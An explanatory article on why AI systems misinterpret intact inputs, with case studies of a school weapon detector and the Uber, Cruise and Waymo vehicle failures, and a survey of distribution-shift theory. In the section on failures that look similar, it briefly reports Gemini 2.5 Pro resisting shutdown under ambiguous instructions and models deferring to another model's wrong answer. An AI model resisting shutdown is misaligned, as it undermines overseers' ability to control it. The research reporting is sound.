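# How AI systems misinterpret their inputs: causes and detection

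## What counts as misinterpreting an input?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system misinterprets, or misreads, an input when the input arrives intact and the system processes it without a fault, but the output depends on something other than the facts that determine the correct answer. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an older medical example in which image models were trained to recognise pneumonia from chest X-rays. Nothing was wrong with the scans or the computers, but the models relied on metal tokens visible in X-rays from different hospitals and had not learned the signs of the disease.

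### Models, training and features

A model is the part of an AI system that turns inputs into outputs. Programmers set up a procedure to train the model rather than writing its rules by hand. The procedure runs through many examples and adjusts the strength of the connections inside the model when the model makes mistakes. The training distribution is the range of inputs and correct answers in those examples, and how often each occurs.

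During training, the model acquires features, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as patterns the model has learned from the data without anyone coding them in. In an image model, the early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Training usually scores only the output, so a feature that predicts the right answer in the examples will raise the score even if it is irrelevant to the question.

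A language model takes in text and produces text. A vision-language model takes in both images and text, and answers in text. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, such as a web browser or a memory. Developers usually combine models with other software to make an AI system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system.

### From the world to an action

An AI system misinterprets an input when the input contains enough information to settle a question but the system's reading of the situation does not match it. The input, which may come from a sensor, a file or a user's message, records or describes part of the world. The model converts it into an internal representation, a long series of numbers that encode its features. From that representation, the model forms a reading, such as that a picture contains a gun or that a customer wants a refund. The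 rest of the processing treats this reading as true, and the system acts on it by, for example, sending an alert, writing a sentence or turning a steering wheel. Misinterpretation occurs between the input and the reading.

An incident at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, shows why it helps to keep the stages apart. On 20 October 2025 the school district's Omnilert system, which searches camera images for weapons, flagged a student, Taki Allen, as possibly armed. Allen was holding a bag of chips. According to the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert came at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal nevertheless reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, and police drew their guns. The state's inspector general for education found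 that the principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds, The Baltimore Banner reported.

So the software misread the picture, and people corrected the error within two minutes. The armed response came from a separate breakdown in how staff passed on messages. People still disagree about what the software reacted to. The inspector general pointed to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand. A company spokesperson pointed to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, in which case some of the fault would lie in the input. Allen's grandfather believes that racial bias played a part, but the inspector general found none. Because all of these features occurred together, a single alert can't show which of them mattered. Testing that would require running the software again on pictures that differ in one feature at a time.

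### A definition by behaviour

An AI system's output does not show what it depended on. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of vision-language models, therefore classifies an answer by comparing it with the model's answer to the same question without the image. Such comparisons also give a workable definition of misinterpretation. A system is misreading its input if its output stays the same when someone changes the fact that should decide it, or if its output changes when someone changes a fact that should make no difference.

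Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, described the image classifiers of the time as too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to relevant ones. Current models can show the same problems. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) changed a scenario to present its background evidence as the discovery of a report. The change added no information about how likely or serious the danger was, but it flipped 48 to 80% of selected decisions across four models. The selected decisions were close calls, 25 per comparison. Over the full set of scenarios, changing how the evidence reached the model left 74 to 97% of decisions unchanged.

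The opposite symptom, an output that stays the same when the input changes, needs more careful interpretation. *SELD* (2026), a study of how evidence disappears when software shortens a text for a model, deleted single sentences that mattered for an answer. In 63 to 78% of usable pairs, the answer stayed the same both after this deletion and after the deletion of a control sentence. These unchanged answers are not necessarily misreadings, because the remaining text may support the same answer, or the model may know it from training. Among unchanged answers in the main test, the study's detection score was higher for the loss of the key sentence than for the loss of an equally long control in 82.7% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The key sentence had therefore often made a difference that the final answer did not show. Replacing the deciding fact so that the correct answer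 changes is a safer test than deleting it. Paired tests use this approach and score the two inputs together.

For comparison, *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports an example of a model depending properly on its input. When testers removed a supporting sentence or paragraph, the probability that the model gave to the supported answer fell in 90 to 97% of cases, by 0.29 to 0.61 on average. Adding an irrelevant sentence or removing a distracting paragraph changed that probability by no more than 0.015 on average.

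A model can misinterpret an input and still give the correct output. *When Models Take Shortcuts* describes neuroscientists who thought they had trained rats to navigate mazes by colour, when the rats were following the smell of the different paints. Similarly, an image model that detects cows by the green of the pasture will be right about most cows. The mistake shows only when the cue and the correct answer don't match, as with a cow on a beach.

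None of this depends on whether models understand anything. Saying that a model "reads" an X-ray, or mistakes one thing for another, is shorthand for how its outputs depend on its inputs. People who disagree about machine understanding can run the same comparison and get the same result.

### Failures that look similar

Other failures can produce an equally wrong output. Suppose a driver photographs a parking sign and asks an AI assistant to say in one word whether the sign permits parking on Sunday at 5 p.m. The sign forbids parking from 4 to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday, so the correct answer is yes.

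| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The photo is clear. The assistant answers "no", and would do so whatever days the sign listed. |
| Sensor fault | A damaged lens blurs the line with the days. |
| Missing information | The driver's photo cuts off the line with the days. |
| Reasoning error | The assistant copies out "Monday to Friday" correctly, then counts Sunday among those days. |
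| Invented fact | The assistant reads the sign correctly and adds a $75 fine that has no source. |
| Knowing disregard | The assistant restates the request for one word in its reasoning, then writes three paragraphs. |

Safety standards for road vehicles also separate faults from misreadings. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) covers faults in a car's electronics in its 26262 series. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without such faults, for example because the system cannot correctly perceive its surroundings. That category is wider than misinterpretation because it also includes hazards from the car's decision-making and from foreseeable misuse by drivers. A sensor covered by ice is not a case of misinterpretation, even if all the electronics work, because no intact input gets through.

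Reading and reasoning are harder to separate. *MMErroR* (2026), a test of whether models can spot mistakes in a chain of reasoning, has separate categories for errors of visual perception, question comprehension, knowledge and reasoning. The first two count as misreadings here. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundary at "identification versus derivation", where perception identifies what a diagram contains and how the parts relate, and reasoning derives an answer from them.

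Their experiment tests which side of this boundary a failure falls on. They gave five models physics and geometry problems, first with the original diagram and then with a correct, human-written description in its place. A model that fails with the diagram but succeeds with the description probably misread the diagram, while one that fails with both probably could not have solved the problem anyway. In physics, the description corrected 61% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures but only 7% of Llama 4 Maverick's. In geometry, it corrected between 33% and 58%, depending on the model. These models are now well behind the best, and the method has a weakness, because a human description may also point out what matters in the diagram and so do part of the reasoning.

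More recent models still often misread their inputs. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models about photographs and videos that people can judge at a glance, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly. Of 8,573 failed answers, 53% involved errors about things visible in the picture, 41% errors about things it only implied, and 5% errors in logic. The share for logic is small partly because the test left out calculation and specialist knowledge. The categories are also partly a matter of convention. For example, Guo and colleagues count the largest cause, missing a decisive visual cue (21%), as a failure to infer what the picture implies, though it could also count as a failure to see what is visible.

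Saying that a model knowingly disregarded an input requires some evidence that it read the input correctly. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studied models that received a wrong answer from another model. In 97% of the reasoning traces from DeepSeek and all of those from Kimi, the model cited the right evidence but followed the wrong answer anyway. This is good evidence against a simple misreading, although citing a passage in a trace does not prove that the passage had any influence. Ambiguous instructions can also make a model appear to disregard its input. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting shutdown once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority.

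### A borderline case

An error can involve both invented facts and a misread input. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models questions about an image without attaching one. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. They invented these details, but they also misread the message by treating it as if it included an image. For this reason, Asadi and colleagues distinguish the behaviour from hallucination, the usual name for invention. A model that makes up a citation in an essay gets a detail wrong in a task it otherwise gets right, whereas these models were wrong about what they had been given.

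*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) resolves such overlaps by choosing the failure whose correction alone would make the answer right. That rule favours misreading here, because a model that read its input correctly would reply that no image had arrived. Replacing the invented details with different ones would still leave the answer wrong, since there is no image for them to match.

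Missing information cannot be the whole explanation for unsupported answers about an image, even if attaching the right image would have prevented them. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions with the right image, a blank image or a wrong one, and made declining the correct response to the blank and wrong images. On new questions with blank or wrong images, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, although the evidence was just as absent as before training. After training, one model also declined to answer on 3.5 to 25% of valid images across four runs.

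### Where misreadings come from

The inputs a model receives in use may come from a different distribution than its training data, which is called distribution shift. A model may rely on a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not make it right. A decision rule built on such a cue is called a shortcut. A model's learned expectation of what is usual may outweigh what the current input shows. The task as stated, whether in a user's words or in the training score, may differ from the task the user or designer intended.

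One failure can have several of these causes. In the pneumonia example, the metal token is a spurious cue that does little visible harm until the model is given scans from a hospital where tokens and disease no longer go together, which is a distribution shift. The descriptions of absent images result from both a learned expectation and a gap between the training score and the intended task. Ahmed and colleagues show that ignoring the image worsens the best achievable training score by exactly I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V provides about the answer A once the question Q is known. This penalty is close to zero when the question nearly determines the answer. The training examples also contain no absent images, so training never penalizes the model for responding to a missing image as though the most likely image for that question were there.

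## Where between sensor and decision do driverless cars misread a scene?

A driverless car goes from input to action many times a second and records much of the process. After an accident, investigators can use those records to find the stage that failed. The software has to detect an object, or register that something is there, and classify it, for example as a pedestrian or a parked car. It also has to remember earlier information, such as where the object was a second ago or what a police officer signalled. Finally, it has to prioritise, or decide which of several demands on the car comes first.

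A driverless car misreads a scene when it fails to detect, classify or remember something in it. It can also read the scene correctly but fail to prioritise, which is a bad decision rather than a misinterpretation. Accidents often involve both kinds of failure.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's experimental software, with a human operator behind the wheel, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor failures during the trip. But the software kept changing its classification of her and never classified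 her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
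| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software predicted an object's movement by combining its earlier positions with a typical goal for its class. A vehicle, for example, would normally continue along its lane. Whenever the object's classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, which would have shown that the woman was walking across the road the whole time. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Even when a label lasted long enough for a short history to build up, the goal for a vehicle or a bicycle was still to travel along the lane, not across it.

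Classifying her correctly once might not have been enough. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use their measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Going by the recorded speeds, the car was then a little over 70 feet from the point of impact and needed nearly 90 feet to stop at the software's braking limit. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software began to slow the car only gradually, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The software's design did not allow hard braking just to soften a crash it could no longer avoid.

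The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone as the probable cause, rather than the misreading. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, which helps even if the classifier keeps making mistakes.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

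On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate what its car had done, found that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before that first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.

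After the robotaxi struck the woman and stopped, its software misread the collision as a side impact rather than a frontal one, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Carrier Management (2024) reported that it drove about 20 feet at 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. A location error made things worse, because the car was already in the lane next to the kerb and did not need to move over.

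Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* notes that the pedestrian had dropped out of view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. However, her feet and lower legs stayed visible in a side camera from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent found no problem with the sensors, as Carrier Management also reported. The car had the evidence it needed in the side camera's images and in its own record of a pedestrian just before the impact.

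Pulling over is a reasonable response to a side impact, so the decision rule may have worked as intended but been given a false reading of what had happened.

### An officer out of sight

The Uber and Cruise accidents involved software several years older than what is on the road today. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the US robotaxi market. It has described more recent failures in recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. These recalls are usually software updates to cars that Waymo owns.

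On 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo car stopped when one of them signalled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises Waymo's filing. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report that probably concerns the same crash, although it omits the exact day. It records a collision in Austin, Texas, at 8 mph, with no injuries.

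The car initially obeyed, so its software must have detected the officer and classified the signal correctly. The order to stop still applied when the officer disappeared from view, but the car behaved as if it didn't. AutoSpies infers that the software lost the order, which would be a failure of memory. The software could also have kept the order but given more weight to the apparently empty intersection. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

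### Construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo's filing on construction zones covers two groups of similar-looking incidents that may have different causes. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these entries to a failure to recognise the signs, but does not distinguish between failing to detect a sign and detecting but misclassifying it.

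On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The filing attributes these incidents to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". If a car recognised the zone but entered it to avoid another hazard, the error was in its decision rather than its perception.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's update improved how its cars recognize construction zones and gave those zones priority over other freeway hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they *may* be in a construction zone, so they no longer need a confident classification to respond more safely.

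A separate recall, over flooded roads, is a clearer example of a car responding wrongly to a correct reading, which better detection would not fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that may slow but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to drive through.

By 29 June, every Waymo car capable of driverless operation had the construction-zone update, but on 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The patrol was running a traffic break. Officers do this by switching on their lights and weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Drivers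 who have never seen a traffic break can usually work out that they should stay behind. The Waymo car's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it classified the patrol vehicles as slow traffic to overtake, or recognised a police operation and gave it too little weight.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November after construction zone incidents, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that, according to the department, Waymo had already taken corrective action over similar incidents in May. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets too.

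On 19 November Waymo filed another recall, for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. According to AutoSpies, the filing lists eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. The earlier update had evidently not covered every kind of closure. Waymo attributed the new incidents to "unusual circumstances", so it is unclear whether recognition or priority failed this time.

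### School buses and the remote assistant

US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove on too early. The cars had detected the buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the problem began with a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do.

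Waymo had already designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a stopped bus could misread another vehicle's intentions and conclude that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The rule against holding up such vehicles would then override the duty to stay put, and the car would move off to clear the path. The rule had not caused this behaviour before the new predictions.

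Waymo changed its software so that getting out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. This should keep the car in place even when the software wrongly determines that it is blocking another vehicle. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault.

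More passings followed, and in at least one the misreading came from a person. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still extended.

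The car's software was right to stop and sensible to ask for help when it was uncertain, but the car then acted on the human's wrong answer. Remote assistance can therefore add a point of failure after the sensors and software, and changing the software's priorities would not prevent this kind of error. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and one documented wrong answer does not explain all the other passings.

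In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 recall had solved the problem, because most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

### Few crashes, repeated misreadings

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared crashes from 2021 through 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles of the kind that people would normally report to the police, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to Jacobs in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.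 ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reported that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

Waymo's own comparison through the end of 2025 produced very similar results, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The two comparisons are not fully independent, because the institute used mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* checked the claim differently, by reviewing reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 12 more, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction.

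The benchmark has limits. In the IIHS results, Waymo's advantage was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin its crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample there was small. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and Jacobs notes that lower speeds usually make crashes less severe. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. Above all, the data contain no freeway driving, so they cannot show how the cars handle closed freeway lanes.

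A low average can also coexist with frequent misreading of particular scenes. A simple model of the crash rate per million miles makes this visible:

R = B + Σ (f × m × c)

B covers crashes that do not result from a misreading, such as most of those in which another driver runs into the car. The sum is over types of scene. For each type, f is the number of times the car encounters that scene per million miles, m is the share of those encounters in which it misreads the scene, and c is the share of misreadings that end in a crash. Traffic breaks and officers at intersections are rare, so f is small. They also provide few training examples, which tends to make m large. But c is often small, because a car that misreads a school bus or a lane closure can still detect and avoid the people and vehicles around it. R would therefore hardly change even if m were close to 1 for some rare scene.

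Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week in 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The 12 school-bus citations in the recall filing fell within about seven weeks, or roughly 14 million miles, which is less than one per million miles. None involved a collision, so they did not add to the crash rate. If all 12 had been reportable crashes, they would have raised the rate from the institute's earlier figure of 1.28 to about 2.1, still around half the human rate.

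Cars that share software can also repeat the same misreading. When one human driver misunderstands a lane closure, others may still read it correctly, but cars running the same software can all make the same mistake, as seven did in the Bay Area on 18 May. Shared software also lets a company correct a fault across the whole fleet within weeks, if it has found the right cause.

A fair comparison of driverless cars and human drivers in rare scenes would count each group's errors per encounter. Waymo's school-bus filing includes the number of citations but not the number of stopped buses its cars met. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass buses illegally, but the filing omits that rate. People also make this mistake. On 12 January, one Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the Austin bus.

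## Why does a model that passed its tests fail on inputs from elsewhere?

Developers collect training data in particular places and periods, and people then use the model in other places and at later times. For example, a developer may train a model on scans from three hospitals and sell it to a fourth, where the scanners and patients differ. The model's test results can then be misleading even if nobody made a mistake in testing.

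To describe the problem exactly, let x stand for an input and y for its correct answer. The training distribution P gives the probability P(x, y) of each such pair in the training data, and the deployment distribution Q gives its probability in use. Under distribution shift, P and Q differ. A model is a rule h that gives the answer h(x), and a loss function scores each answer, here 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The model's expected error under each distribution is:

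err_P(h) = Σ P(x, y) × loss(h(x), y)

err_Q(h) = Σ Q(x, y) × loss(h(x), y)

Both sums run over all possible pairs. Training lowers err_P, but users experience err_Q.

Developers usually test a model on examples they held back from training, which also come from P, so the test estimates err_P. Suppose a model identifies animals in photographs and gets 2% of daytime photos and 20% of night photos wrong. If 5% of photos from P are taken at night, its expected error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%, and a test on 10,000 photos will usually land within about 0.3 points of that. At a site where half the photos are taken at night, the same model has an error of 11%. Testing on more photos from P would not reveal this higher error, because it would only estimate the 2.9% more precisely.

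### Three kinds of shift

The probability of a pair can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is how common an input is, and P(y | x) is how likely an answer is given that input. P(y) is how common an answer is, and P(x | y) is how likely an input is among cases with that answer. The kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
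|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | The right answer for each input | A wildlife camera takes more photos at night. |
| Label shift | How common each answer is | What cases with each answer look like | A disease becomes rarer, but looks the same on a scan. |
| Concept shift | The right answer for some inputs | Possibly everything else | A mailbox gets a new owner, who wants newsletters that the old owner marked as spam. |

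*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines covariate shift and label shift this way, but calls label shift "target shift". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same definitions to large pretrained models.

Real shifts often combine more than one type, and how a shift is classified can depend on what counts as the input. In the pneumonia example, a complete scan may show the same things about disease at another hospital, which would make the move a covariate shift. But for a model that responds only to the metal token, the relation between that cue and the disease has changed, as in a concept shift.

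### The same alarm with a different meaning

Label shift can make a detector's alarms much less reliable without changing the detector's behaviour. Suppose it has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it raises an alarm in 90% of true cases, and 95% specificity, meaning that it stays silent in 95% of the others. For 10,000 inputs, the results are:

| | 10% of inputs are true cases | 1% of inputs are true cases |
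|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 15% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 95.0% |

Overall accuracy rises slightly, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the change. A weapon detector could have this problem if its developer tested it on pictures that often contained guns and a school then used it on pictures that almost never did.

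If only the base rate has changed, the operator can work out the new one without any correct answers. When a share π of inputs are true cases, the detector raises an alarm for a share q = 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) of all inputs. Solving for π gives:

π = (q − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

An alarm rate of 5.85% therefore implies that 1% of inputs are true cases. Kimura and Hino describe a version for many classes, black box shift estimation, which uses a table of how often the model confuses each class with each of the others.

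A shift can also raise accuracy even though the model is misreading its inputs. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses classifiers for tabular data and shows that their answer approaches a constant for inputs very far from the training data. On one income dataset, that constant is "low income". Always giving that answer can be more accurate for women than the classifier's normal predictions, because fewer women in the data have high incomes. On a dataset of forest types, the constant fits the new data badly, so accuracy falls. In both cases, the classifier is misreading its inputs because its answer no longer depends on them.

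### What theory can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a yes-or-no classifier's error after a shift. Leaving out a term for the limited number of samples, it is:

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The term err_P(h) is the error before the shift, which an ordinary test estimates.

The distance d(P, Q) measures how much inputs from P differ from inputs from Q for the kind of model in use. Any two rules the model could have learned disagree on some fraction of inputs from P and some fraction of inputs from Q. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs of rules, is ½ d(P, Q). Measuring disagreement doesn't require correct answers, so developers can estimate d(P, Q) from unlabelled inputs.

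The best joint rule, h*, is the single rule with the lowest sum of errors on P and Q. The last term, λ, is that sum.

The proof compares h with h*. On Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on Q is at most ½ d higher than on P. On P, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

The newsletter example shows why λ matters. Suppose Ana and Omar receive the same mix of email, 30% of it newsletters, which Ana wants and Omar considers spam. A filter that is always right for Ana misclassifies 30% of Omar's mail. Their inputs have the same distribution, so d = 0. Any rule must be wrong about each newsletter for either Ana or Omar, so λ = 30%. The bound is therefore 0 + 0 + 30%, which equals the filter's error for Omar.

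But nobody could learn this from Omar's unlabelled mail, which looks just like Ana's. Because λ includes an error on Q, measuring it requires correct answers from Q. The bound is useful when there are other reasons to think λ is small, such as most people agreeing about what is spam.

Most of the bounds reviewed in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) also contain a term that developers cannot estimate from the data they have. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ with a distance between the correct labelling rules in the two settings. This distance is easier to interpret but still depends on the correct answers in Q.

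### Reweighting the examples

If the shift is purely a covariate shift, developers can correct for it with importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by w(x) = Q(x) / P(x). The expected weighted loss on P is then the expected error on Q:

Σ P(x) P(y | x) × [Q(x) / P(x)] × loss = Σ Q(x) P(y | x) × loss = err_Q(h)

The last step is valid because covariate shift leaves P(y | x) unchanged. In the wildlife example, night photos get a weight of 0.50 / 0.05 = 10 and daytime photos get a weight of 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53. The weighted test error is 11%, which is correct for the new site, and calculating it requires no labelled photos from there.

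The method can't help when the training data has no examples of some kind of input, such as night photos, because there is nothing to reweight. It also becomes unstable when a few examples carry most of the weight. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For 10,000 test photos in the wildlife example, it is 1,900, so the weighted estimate is roughly as uncertain as an unweighted one from 1,900 photos.

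Larger differences between P and Q can make this much worse, so the method tends to work worst where the shift is largest. Mathematical guarantees for the method need the average squared weight to be finite, and according to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017), it often isn't in practice. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) reports that small effective samples are common when inputs have many dimensions, as images do. Developers usually have to estimate the weights too, and Kimura and Hino note that these estimates become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart.

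The weights can also lose their effect when developers use them to train a neural network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights affected the networks early in training, but the effect faded as training went on. A likely reason is that a large network can fit every training example, so it doesn't have to trade mistakes on one class against mistakes on another. Penalising large connection strengths restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated these experiments with consistent results. Developers can still use weights to estimate the error of a finished model.

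### How much accuracy models lose

The best-known collection of real shifts is now mainly of historical interest, because its models are far smaller than today's. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with help from specialists in each field. Four of their results were:

| Task | Shift | Accuracy without the shift | Accuracy with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
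| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Completing computer code | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

A model may score lower on new data because the data is harder rather than because of a shift. In one dataset, the task was to find heads of wheat in photos of fields, which is harder where the wheat grows densely. Koh and colleagues therefore trained one model on old fields and another on a mixture of old and new fields, then tested both on the new ones. The model trained on the mixture scored 63.3%, and the other scored 49.6%. The fields were equally difficult for both models, so difficulty can't explain the gap.

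Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed for shifts. On most datasets these did no better than ordinary training. They helped on the toxic comment dataset, where the best method raised accuracy for the worst group from 56% to 70%, still well below the average of 92%.

Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large drops in accuracy, so these results don't show how much a typical shift reduces accuracy. They left out several realistic shifts that made little difference, including one in which models had to recognise objects on the road in new locations.

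### The accuracy line and its exceptions

Accuracy often falls when the inputs shift, but the size of the fall can be quite predictable. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy before a shift against its accuracy afterwards. With both axes rescaled to stretch out values near 0% and 100%, the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models for a re-collected version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and 98.4% for satellite images. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data from the original distribution moved it along the line but not away from it.

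Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple case with two classes of data scattered around opposite centres. Suppose a shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the width of the scatter by γ. If Φ⁻¹ is the rescaling of the axes, then approximately:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) = (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P)

When α / γ = 0.7, the shift would lower a model's accuracy from 95% to about 87.5%, or from 99% to about 95%. The result assumes that the rest of the shift is in a random direction, unrelated to what the model learned.

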